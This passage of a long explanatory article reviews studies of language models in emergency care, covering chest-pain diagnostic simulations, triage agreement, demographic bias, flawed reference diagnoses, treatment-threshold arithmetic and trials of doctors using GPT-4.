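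| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.21 | $379 | 22.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.05 | $343 | 27.2% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.04 | $374 | 23.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 2.98 | $355 | 31.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.96 | $310 | 34.4% |
| **Emergency physicians** | **2.70** | **$613** | **33.6%** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.69 | $479 | 39.2% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.68 | $123 | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.51 | $461 | 46.4% |

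The percentages are consistent with a total of 125 time-critical patients, of whom the doctors missed 42 and the safest model missed 28. Five of the nine models missed fewer than the doctors. These doctors were emergency specialists, unlike the internists in the Boston experiment, so the result deserves some weight. But they read machine-translated American cases in unfamiliar software, and each doctor had a different set of patients. Their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, so the average depends heavily on who took part. Wu and colleagues describe the comparison as a first step towards a larger study.

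The 33.6% from EDBench-CP is not an estimate of how often emergency doctors miss heart attacks and lung clots in practice. Nor is it directly comparable with the 3.2% that Lin and colleagues estimated for older Americans, which counts only patients whom a department had sent home. Still, a gap this large suggests that the simulation removes much of what protects real patients. A simulated case ends at the diagnosis, whereas a real patient whose lung clot is mistaken for heart failure will usually stay in hospital, where someone may notice that he isn't improving.

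### Asking for the wrong tests and misreading the right ones

A model can miss a lung clot because it never ordered the scan, or because it had the scan and drew the wrong conclusion. To separate these, Wu and colleagues ran every case in two further ways. In one, the model had to answer from the arrival information alone. In the other, it received every recorded result at once. If *B* is a model's score on the arrival information, *F* its score on the full record and *G* its score when it chooses its own tests, then

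share of the benefit obtained = (*G* − *B*) / (*F* − *B*).

A model that scores 2 on arrival information, 4 on the full record and 3 when it chooses its own tests has gained half of the benefit that the evidence could give. Most of the models gained between two fifths and four fifths, so poor choice of tests lowered their scores considerably. All ten scored similarly on arrival information alone, but they differed much more in how well they could use the evidence.

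In 45% of the failed cases, the same model also failed with the whole record in front of it, so better test ordering wouldn't fix everything. Wu and colleagues found that many errors came from giving one result too much weight. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one troponin result when three were available. Some treated a negative troponin as proof that the heart was fine, although unstable angina, a dangerous narrowing of the coronary arteries, can leave troponin normal. Others ruled out a heart attack but never ordered the CT scan that would have shown a torn aorta or a clot. A senior doctor supervising a model could check for this quite quickly by asking which dangerous causes nobody has tested for.

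Adding an image of the ECG tracing barely changed the scores. The three models with medical training scored no higher than general models of similar size and reached the 20-step limit far more often. When Hulu-Med-30A3 reached the limit, two thirds of its steps were repeat orders for a test that the simulation had already reported as unavailable, most often a CT scan. On a real shift, a doctor or ordinary software would have to stop such a loop.

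Not all of the recorded failures were bad medicine. In 211 of 4,000 runs, a model asked for something the simulation didn't offer, and most of these requests were to wait and repeat a measurement, call a consultant or begin treatment. Any of these might be right for the woman with chest pain whose first troponin is normal, but the simulation scores diagnoses and can't give credit for a sensible decision to wait.

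The way the researchers prepared the cases may also have biased the results. The only written histories were in discharge summaries, which often reveal the answer, so the researchers had Qwen3.8-27B rewrite each one as it might have read on arrival. The same model then ranked first. If it had left clues that only it could use, it should have had a clear lead when given the arrival information alone. It didn't, so its first place is probably genuine.

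Language models also struggle with the early stages of a case outside emergency care. In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues tested models at successive stages of a case. According to Science Media Centre Spain, they concluded that the models' reasoning was still limited for initial diagnosis and that nobody should rely on it without a medical professional's supervision. In an emergency department, the initial diagnosis determines which tests come next, so an error can make later results look more reassuring than they should.

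### Testing too much or too little

Unnecessary tests can harm patients. A needless CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to further procedures, and delays the next person who needs the scanner. But missing a torn aorta because the scan seemed expensive is worse. A model therefore has to match its testing to the risk, and low testing costs alone don't show that it has.

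Qwen3.8-27B had a median cost of $105 across the 400 patients, the price of one ECG and two blood draws, so for at least half of them it can't have ordered a CT scan of the chest arteries. The other models had medians of $326 or more. Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate model but missed 42 dangerous conditions, compared with 34 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose median cost was $374. The difference of eight patients could be chance, and it shrank to three on the doctors' 307 cases. Still, a hospital that chose by accuracy and cost would pick Qwen3.8-27B without learning that another model might be safer.

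The doctors erred in the other direction. They spent $613, well above the $408 median price of ordering everything in a patient's record once, which suggests that they often requested tests the original American team had not ordered. Wu and colleagues attribute the spending to defensive medicine in China, where doctors tend to gather more results before they decide. Doctors anywhere might also order more tests for an unfamiliar patient on a screen.

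Microsoft designed its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) partly to control this kind of cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model plays five doctors who debate a case. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth vetoes expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks that the orders are valid and consistent.

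The researchers tested the system on 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model held the full case and released a finding only when specifically asked for it. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 model working alone got 78.6% of the diagnoses right at an estimated testing cost of $7,850 per case, more than twice the doctors' average of $2,963. With o3 inside MAI-DxO, accuracy was 79.9% and the cost fell to $2,397. For an emergency department, this may be the paper's most useful result, because it suggests that software around a model can remove a lot of needless testing without making the diagnoses worse.

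The accuracy comparison with doctors has since changed. In the preprint, doctors scored 20%, which led to the claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83%, while doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. MAI-DxO was therefore a little more than twice as accurate as doctors who could look things up, as they can at work. The doctors still had to work alone, though a generalist with one of these patients would normally telephone a specialist, and the study included no specialist teams.

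The journal cases are also a poor sample of emergency patients. Editors choose them because they are instructive, and nearly all have a specific and often rare answer, but the most common discharge diagnosis in Wu and colleagues' collection was "chest pain". A system that performs well on the journal cases may keep looking for a rare disease in someone who has a strained muscle.

The published study also included a second set of more typical emergency cases, which KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* describes as scenarios from a major database of emergency admissions. EconoTimes reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on these cases and doctors scored 47%. This gap is large and more relevant to an emergency department than the 83%. But the overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors involved dangerous conditions, such as a torn aorta, rather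 than minor ones, such as a sprain.

The Microsoft and EDBench-CP results are hard to compare because the two simulations treat missing tests differently. Nori and colleagues' system first replied "Not Available" when a test was not in the published case. They found that this told people they were on the wrong track, so they had the language model invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 real and invented responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. EDBench-CP replies that no result is available and still charges for the test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this penalizes reasonable alternatives and reveals what the treating team left out. Invented results make the simulation smoother, but they depend on a language model's estimate of what the patient's results would have been.

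Both simulations also leave out time. In them, a scan that takes three hours to arrange costs the same as one available immediately, although the delay could matter more than the price for a patient with a torn aorta. Microsoft's next study should be more realistic, as it will test how well the tool triages patients in the waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess, according to KSL. The researchers will compare the tool's assessments with doctors' independent assessments, EconoTimes reports, though Microsoft has not given a start date.

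### Ranking urgency

Triage requires less knowledge of rare disease than diagnosis does, but it has to be quick. Many departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to level 5 for those who need no tests or procedures. Staff ask, in a fixed order, whether the patient needs life-saving help now, whether waiting would be risky, and how many kinds of test or treatment the patient will probably need. Abnormal vital signs can then move the patient to a more urgent level.

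*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the 25 doctors who assigned ESI levels at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. It used the records of 39,375 patients, far more than any of the diagnostic studies. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, and any vital signs and level of consciousness the doctors had recorded.

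The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of κ, the statistic that corrects for lucky agreement. Plain κ treats every disagreement alike, so it counts a level 1 patient placed at level 5 as no worse than one placed at level 2. Weighted κ squares the gap between the two levels, which makes a four-level error count sixteen times as much as a one-level error. It can be written as

κ_w = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

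where *D*ₒ is the average squared gap between the doctor's level and the model's, and *D*ₑ is the average squared gap if someone shuffled the model's answers among the patients at random. If the actual gap averages 0.4 and shuffling would give 0.8, κ_w is 0.5.

DeepSeek had the highest agreement with the doctors, a moderate 0.467. Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465, and GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode scored lowest, at 0.176. Claude Sonnet 4's score is about 0.467 in the paper's abstract but 0.402 in its results section. The models tended to over-triage, rating patients as more urgent than the doctors did.

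Weighted κ doesn't distinguish over-triage, which rates a patient as more urgent than the condition requires, from under-triage, which rates the patient as less urgent. Moving a heart attack from level 2 to the less urgent level 3 lowers the score as much as moving a sprained ankle from level 4 up to level 3. The first error could lead to a death in the waiting room, while the second gives a patient a higher place in the queue than they need. A hospital would need to see the two kinds of error separately before it let a model influence triage.

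Other results from Thessaloniki show that the direction of error can vary widely. Nedos and colleagues also asked the models which patients needed admission. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of the patients whom doctors admitted, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25%. The models also had to choose where in the hospital to send patients, including the shock room for the sickest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 for ophthalmology but only 0.19 for the shock room. A likely reason is that patients with eye problems nearly always mention the eye, whereas a patient who "feels weak" could have a cold or septic shock.

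The published scores also leave out unusable answers, such as the name of a clinic that doesn't exist. These made up 9.6% of DeepSeek's answers, covering 3,794 patients. In a live department, a nurse would have to triage those patients without the model's help.

A German comparison suggests that better instructions would raise the scores. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* used the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Agreement with the nurses' ESI levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only leading the model through the triage procedure step by step achieved 0.75, which approaches the agreement that other studies report between human staff. The Thessaloniki researchers used one general instruction that asked for urgency, destination and admission together, so their score of 0.467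 may reflect the instruction as much as the models.

Even so, the German study found two problems for anyone supervising such a system. The models were overconfident, and the average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the test, the output also varied substantially in 23% of cases. A nurse who is unsure about a suggestion could ask again and get a different urgency level, with no good way to know which one to trust.

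### When the model and the staff disagree

Both of these studies treat the staff's decision as correct, so every disagreement looks like a mistake by the model. A smaller study in Riyadh, *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), tested that assumption. It compared ChatGPT, running GPT-4, with frontline emergency doctors for 138 patients. Both used a five-level Canadian scale, and they agreed about 86% of the time. When they disagreed, a consultant reviewed the patient's information without knowing either answer.

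The consultants reviewed 21 patients and chose the frontline doctor's level for 13 and ChatGPT's for nine (one patient is counted in both totals). ChatGPT was wrong more often, but a study that used the frontline doctor's level as the standard would have marked it wrong for several patients where a consultant thought it was right. The consultants moved all four patients whom ChatGPT had placed at the highest urgency down a level. They also thought the frontline doctors had been too cautious with about a third of the 21 patients.

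With only 21 patients, the proportions are very uncertain. Nobody reviewed the cases in which the doctor and the model agreed, so the study can't show how often both were wrong. Those errors are the hardest for human oversight to catch, because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

A better standard would be what happened to the patient afterwards, which some older kinds of AI already use. The triage tool that Taylor and colleagues evaluated in *NEJM AI* in 2025 uses conventional machine learning rather than a language model. Trained on past visits, it estimates a patient's risk of outcomes such as intensive care or hospital admission, then recommends an urgency level to the nurse. Because it predicts recorded events, a hospital can check whether its estimates are calibrated. Good results for a tool like this don't show that a chatbot can assign triage levels well, even though both may be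 called "AI triage".

Outcomes are an imperfect standard. A patient may avoid intensive care because staff treated them quickly, and would then count as never having been in much danger. Admission also depends on how many beds are free. Checking against outcomes would still reveal some errors that measuring agreement with staff misses.

### Differences between patients

Agreement with staff is an especially poor standard if staff treat some groups of patients worse than others. Nedos and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients often receive less urgent triage levels than white patients. A model that perfectly matched those decisions would reproduce the disparity. The team couldn't check for this disparity in Thessaloniki because the hospital doesn't record ethnicity.

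One way around the problem is to change only the patient's social description and see whether the advice changes. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) did this with 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. The study gave nine models 32 versions of each case, all with the same clinical details. One version had no social description, and the others identified the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or wealthy.

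The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the doctors' baseline would justify. They suggested CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. Only the descriptions differed between the versions, so they must have caused these changes. This is stronger evidence of bias than a difference in accuracy between two groups of real patients.

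All nine models are now old, and later ones could be better or worse. Researchers can easily repeat the test on new models, since it needs only past cases and edited descriptions. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has almost no chance of noticing this kind of error. If a model suggests a mental health assessment for a gay man with chest pain, the suggestion may look reasonable, and the doctor won't see what the model would have recommended if the notes hadn't mentioned that he was gay.

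Age, sex and existing illness can also affect the result less directly, through patients' symptoms. In 20.3% of the visits in EDBench-CP, the triage nurse recorded something other than chest pain, such as breathlessness, palpitations or weakness, and a doctor identified the chest pain later. Such presentations are more common among women, older people and patients with diabetes. Time-critical diagnoses were slightly more common when the chest pain was identified later (18.8%, compared with 15.8% of the other patients). A model that sees only the triage note in these cases would have to suspect a heart attack from a symptom such as weakness.

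## What does a likely diagnosis leave undecided?

Even if a future model named the right condition for nearly every emergency patient, somebody would still have to gather the information it works from, weigh each treatment against its risks, and go back to see whether the patient was improving. Better technology could take over some of this work, but the rest depends on what the patient values or on having a person in the room. In most of these studies, a diagnosis also counts as right if it agrees with a reference diagnosis, which can itself be wrong.

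### The record is already someone's judgement

A model's assessment of the woman with chest pain depends on what the junior doctor chose to ask and write down. If nobody asked about the long flight she took last week, the record won't mention it, and a clot in the lung will look less likely than it is. The same entry, "no leg swelling", could mean that the doctor compared both calves or left a template's default wording in place.

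Even a bare list of the tests ordered shows what the staff were thinking. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as demographic details and the first day's charges. A charge shows that a doctor ordered a test but not what the test found. The models still predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, which means that when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they gave the higher risk to the one who died 89% of the time. Published models that used the full record did about as well.

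These were inpatients and an older kind of AI, but the result is also a problem for using AI as a second opinion in an emergency department. A model's predictions can look good because the staff were already worried. The model may have the least information when nobody is worried yet, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

Language models may have a similar weakness. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission. Of the diagnoses that the evidence clearly supported, 43% already appeared in the text given to the models. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. A clinician who read the same kind of record did about equally well on both (45% and 48%). The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also reports that GPT-5.5 found 77% of the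 supported diagnoses overall, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 65% for either kind.

### What cameras and microphones can add

Current models can also work with images, sound and video, so they don't have to rely on notes alone. The benefit so far is uneven. In the chest-pain simulation, adding an image of the ECG barely changed the scores, but Wu and colleagues also supplied a machine-written report of the same tracing, which left less for the image to add. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which five models interpreted a head scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blockage for a bleed, and put it on the wrong side of the brain. Confusing the two is very serious, because drugs that dissolve a clot could kill a patient who is bleeding. The test used only one scan, so it can't show how often such errors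 happen.

Research on video consultations has made more progress. In *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) present a Google research system that talks to patients over live video, and report that it performed at expert level in a randomised study. They point out that a doctor normally notices a patient's gait, breathing and visible discomfort. The accompanying paper, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), cites evidence that clinicians can guide patients through parts of a neurological, respiratory, skin or joint examination by video.

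The consultations were simulated outside an emergency department. Real emergency patients may be too confused, sick or in pain to lift an arm or take a deep breath when asked, as an actor can. Still, a system like this could ask about the flight without a doctor's prompting, and a camera could show that the woman was grey and sweating. Such systems will therefore probably depend less on a doctor's choice of questions as the technology improves.

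A camera can't feel whether a patient's abdomen is rigid or find a weak pulse in her foot. Someone also has to take the blood, attach the ECG leads and hold an ultrasound probe in the right place. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their cases could not be solved from the record, because the decisive evidence was either care at another hospital or a bedside finding that nobody wrote down. Better links between hospitals' records would help with the outside care, but somebody has to examine the patient to get the bedside finding.

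### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

An accuracy figure depends on someone having established what was really wrong with each patient. Li and colleagues tested how well the evidence available at admission supported the diagnoses recorded for the emergency visit. They used a language model to check 242,729 diagnoses, and four clinicians re-audited its judgements. Specific findings supported 32.7% of the diagnoses, and indirect evidence, such as a medicine the patient took at home, supported 37.0%. The other 30.4% had no support in the record at that point. Some depended on later results, such as bacterial cultures, or on scans from another hospital.

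The 30.4% probably overstates the problem. Only 16% of the records in the study included blood results, because the hospital's system usually dated them at or after admission. The emergency doctors may well have seen some of the missing results. But where the evidence did arrive later, it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for not naming the diagnosis at admission.

The recorded diagnoses came from billing, so they leave out anything a doctor considered and ruled out. A clinician who worked from the same kind of record listed 2.6 diagnoses per patient, compared with about 1.4 recorded, and lost marks for sensible caution. Training a model on the recorded diagnoses can make it less likely to mention an unconfirmed danger. Li and colleagues' trained model flagged 54% of recorded time-critical conditions, while the clinician flagged 78% but raised more false alarms.

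The choice of tests also affects what goes into the reference. Suppose 10 out of 100 patients have a clot in the lung, but doctors scan only those with typical symptoms and find seven. The study would count three false alarms for a model that correctly identified all ten, but no errors for a model that copied the doctors' habits and identified the same seven. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, warns that this can also hide bias when doctors underdiagnose a condition in one group of patients.

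Diagnoses are hardest to check for patients who are sent home. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis*, a study of emergency patients with breathlessness, explains that a hospital stay usually ends with a summary of several days of tests, whereas patients sent home have none. This is one reason so many studies, including those from Boston and Zhejiang, used only admitted patients. In the breathlessness study, experienced emergency physicians reviewed more than a thousand visits by hand, and the model performed about equally well with and without the corrected labels. That result is reassuring for this model, but it doesn't show that other studies can skip the review.

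The reference diagnosis used to judge a system can also be circular. Furlan (2026) reports on a system that used language models to help decide whether a heart problem had caused a patient to faint. Two investigators set the reference cause for 266 patients by reading the emergency department's reports. If those reports missed a heart problem, the investigators could easily have missed it too. The study also tested predictions of harm within 30 days, which follow-up can check independently. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.57 for the cause and 0.43 for later harm. The score for later harm, though lower, may be more useful to a doctor deciding whether the patient can go home.

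Research teams could fix much of this with longer follow-up, independent panels and access to later records from other hospitals. Li and colleagues also suggest letting models mark a diagnosis as suspected and giving credit for such answers. These changes would not settle the dispute over the AHRQ review, because whether "chest pain" can be a final diagnosis depends on what people want from an emergency diagnosis.

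### Is a 15% chance enough to treat?

Doctors often have to treat before they are certain. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before treatment is worth its risks. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which starts by giving a value, or utility, to each of four possible outcomes:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
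|---|---|---|
| Treat | *U*₁ | *U*₂ |
| Do not treat | *U*₃ | *U*₄ |

If *p* is the probability of disease, the average value of treating is *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂, and the average value of not treating is *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄. The net benefit of treating someone who has the disease is *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃. The net harm of treating someone who doesn't have it is *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂. The advantage of treating over not treating is therefore

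*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*,

and this is greater than zero when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that the doctor is considering a blood thinner and thinks there is a 15% chance that the woman has a clot in her lung. If *H* is 1 and *B* is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so the doctor should treat. Now suppose she had a bleeding stomach ulcer last month, which raises *H* to 3. The threshold becomes 3/12, or 25%, so the doctor should not treat, even though the probability of a clot is still 15%. The ulcer would probably raise the threshold further by lowering *B*, since patients who do have a clot can also bleed.

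This rule assumes that no other test is available. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives one threshold for when to start testing and another for when to treat without a test. Let *s* be the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects, *f* the share without it whom the test wrongly flags, and *r* the harm of the test itself. Testing is the best choice when *p* lies between

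(*fH* + *r*) / (*fH* + *sB*) and ((1 − *f*)*H* − *r*) / ((1 − *f*)*H* + (1 − *s*)*B*).

If a scan detects 95% of clots, wrongly flags 5% of patients without one and has a harm of 0.05, it is worth doing when the probability of a clot is between about 1% and 64% without the ulcer, or 2% and 85% with it. At 15%, the woman should have the scan whether or not she has the ulcer. The decision about the blood thinner then matters mainly for the hours before the scan, or if she can't have one. If a model had supplied only "pulmonary embolism, 15%", the doctor would still have had to weigh the scan's accuracy and harm, and the effect of the ulcer, to make both decisions.

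Better models could estimate *p* and this woman's risk of bleeding more accurately, but they could not infer from medical data how bad she would consider a major bleed compared with a clot.

Patients differ greatly in how bad they consider a bleed compared with a clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most consider a bleed about three quarters as bad, but some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, while others would accept none. They applied these preferences to a decision outside emergency care, whether patients who have already had months of treatment for a clot should continue with a blood thinner. The drug prevented about 81% of repeat clots in a trial, and their calculation uses a 4.8% risk of major bleeding. If a patient considers a bleed and a clot equally bad, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. With the more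 typical preference, the threshold falls to 4.4%, so a patient with a 5% risk should continue treatment if they have the typical preference, but not if they consider the two equally bad.

The same paper shows that the formula is easy to misapply. When applied directly to the trial, the original version gave 83% as the probability of disease above which to treat, far higher than any guideline would suggest. The calculation had counted the chance of another clot twice, once as the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment. Software that calculates thresholds for doctors could make the same mistake and still display a precise-looking percentage.

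Toma and Yusupov argue that population statistics canngive the certainty that a decision about one patient requires. They are right that a doctor can't tell from a well-calibrated estimate of 15% whether this woman has a clot. But the threshold model shows that a doctor can make a reasonable decision without knowing, as doctors have to do all the time. The decision is hard to automate because it requires weighing harms, which would be necessary even if the doctor were certain about the clot.

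The name of a disease doesn't always determine the type of treatment. Wu and colleagues give the example of a bleed within the wall of the first part of the aorta, which calls for surgery, and a tear further down, which doctors usually treat with drugs. A marking scheme that accepted "acute aortic problem" for both would miss the difference that matters most to the patient. Other circumstances also affect the choice of treatment. In Science Media Centre's collection of reactions to the Boston study, Joseph Alderman, an NHS anaesthetist, pointed out that the right treatment for one patient may be wrong for another with very similar medical facts.

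### A suggestion made at triage goes out of date

When the woman arrives, her chance of a heart attack is about 15%, as in the UK cohort. Assume for illustration that a repeat troponin test three hours later is positive in 98% of patients with a heart attack and 10% of those without one. Among 100 patients like her, about 14.7 would have a heart attack and test positive, and 8.5 would test positive without a heart attack. A positive result raises her chance of a heart attack to 63%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.4%. If the screen still shows the triage suggestion, its 15% is now badly wrong whichever result she gets.

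Reassessment also includes watching how the patient responds to treatment, but her response can mislead. If her pain fades after an antacid, the doctor may suspect reflux, but heart pain can ease by itself at the same time. If her blood pressure drops after a drug that widens the blood vessels, the cause may be the drug or a failing heart. The monitor shows the same number in either case, so someone has to examine her and perhaps stop the drug to find out.

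Some AI systems are designed to keep up with such changes. *A novel deep learning algorithm for real-time prediction of clinical deterioration* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes one built with data from a South Korean emergency department. It is a predictive model and doesn't generate advice. Each time a new item arrives, such as a measurement or blood result, it estimates the patient's risk of deterioration over 12 periods, from one to 12 hours ahead. Deterioration means a cardiac arrest, a breathing tube, drugs to support the circulation or a doctor's order for intensive care. Doctors often learn more from a trend than from a single value. For example, a heart rate of 105 is reassuring if it was 130 an hour ago but worrying if it was 80. The system therefore also takes account of how old each item is.

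A language model could be rerun in much the same way, and software could hide or clearly date its earlier suggestions. That would fix much of the problem, but the new answer would still depend on new measurements, and there are none if nobody has checked a patient in the corridor for three hours. Choi and colleagues expect more frequent predictions for patients whom staff observe more often, which makes sense if staff have correctly judged who is at risk. Wearable sensors could help with patients whose risk staff have misjudged.

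Some delay would remain even then. In Li and colleagues' data, laboratory results became readable a median of 1.2 hours after the time recorded for the test, and radiology reports 1.8 hours after. Faster laboratories and automatic image reading could shorten these delays. Once the system detects a deterioration, a nurse or doctor still has to reach the patient and open the airway, give fluids or start chest compressions, so an early warning is of little use if everyone who could respond is busy with other patients.

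### When it is safe to go home

Disposition depends on more than the diagnosis, and experienced doctors can disagree about it. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* examined decisions about admission, imaging and antibiotics in an emergency department. A physician who read the notes made the same decision as the treating team in only 78% to 83% of cases. Some of the disagreement may come from information missing from the notes, and the researchers accept that the original decision may not have been the best care.

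Many patients leave the emergency department without a named disease. *Identifying Emergency Department Symptom-Based Diagnoses with the Unified Medical Language System* found that 37.5% of 3,642 patients sent home from one department were diagnosed with only a sign or symptom, such as chest pain. For these patients, a safe discharge depends on whether the doctor has excluded the urgent causes and on what will happen if the symptoms return.

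Before the woman with chest pain goes home, someone needs to check that her pain is under control and that she can walk without becoming breathless. They should also find out whether she can get her medicines, whether anyone will be with her tonight and whether she understands which symptoms mean she should return. A model could arrange a follow-up appointment, write clear instructions in her own language and ask her to explain them in her own words. A nurse may learn more from asking her, because the nurse can see if she is nodding without understanding.

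Patients may differ on whether the remaining 0.4% chance of a heart attack is low enough to go home. At that risk, about one in 250 patients like her would be sent home with a heart attack. She might accept this because she has a child to look after. Another patient with the same results, who lives alone an hour from the nearest hospital, might prefer to stay for one more blood test.

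## Do doctors decide better with its suggestions?

A model's suggestions can be accurate and still not help, because the doctor may dismiss the right ones and follow the wrong ones. Researchers test for this by giving some doctors a model and others only their usual references, then comparing the results. The best-known early trials used GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most capable model in 2023. These trials are still relevant even though GPT-4 is long out of date, because doctors have changed much less than the models have.

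### The GPT-4 trials

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half also had GPT-4. Just over half were attendings, but only five worked in emergency medicine. The vignettes were based on real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

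For each patient, the doctors filled in a form with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Markers who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the forms. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 added 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When they gave GPT-4 the same forms to fill in without a doctor, its median score was 92%.

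The trial had enough doctors to detect a difference of about 8 points but could easily have missed a smaller one, so that result is weaker evidence that doctors waste good advice than its fame suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, likewise notes that the confidence interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the interval of 0.9 to 4.0 is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

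The 92% score also needs careful interpretation. It comes from three runs through six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The final diagnosis earned at most two points per case, and most of the remaining points were for listing plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against them. A language model fills in that kind of form very thoroughly, but a doctor with ten minutes per case may not, so part of the gap is a difference in how much each wrote down.

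Still, the doctors with GPT-4 could have gotten all of that text by asking for it. Goh and colleagues suspected that many of them wrote poor prompts. This is plausible, since 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot once or never. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. According to the review, the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

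A second trial by largely the same team had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 92 doctors what to do for a patient when there is no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a lump in a patient's lung by chance might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or repeat scans if the patient has little time to live. Nearly three quarters of the doctors were attendings, and 18 worked in emergency medicine. They received each of the five cases in stages and couldn't change earlier answers. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.

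Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The scores look low because the marking schemes listed every answer an expert panel considered reasonable, and nobody would give them all. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

In the management trial, doctors using GPT-4 gained 12.1 points on diagnostic questions and 6.1 on management questions, so the trial doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, suggests that the trials' results may have differed because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. Scoring is a plausible explanation because the management trial gave marks for good answers but deducted none for bad ones, and Goh and colleagues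 accept that the GPT-4 group may have scored better simply by writing more.

Doctors using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues think the conversation may have given doctors a pause to consider the patient's circumstances. That would be a good use of two minutes in a clinic, but an emergency doctor with eight patients would need another 16 minutes.

### Training, live advice and certified software

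If poor prompting was the problem, better instructions or training should help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial prompted by the first GPT-4 result, doctors used a version of GPT-4 that already had instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician, so they didn't have to write their own. Qazi and colleagues' trial, in a lower-middle-income country, combined a model with training in how to use AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites the two trials as evidence that the benefit may depend on training or a designed workflow, not on access to a model alone. That seems likely, but a trial would have to give the same model to trained and untrained doctors to show that training itself made the difference.

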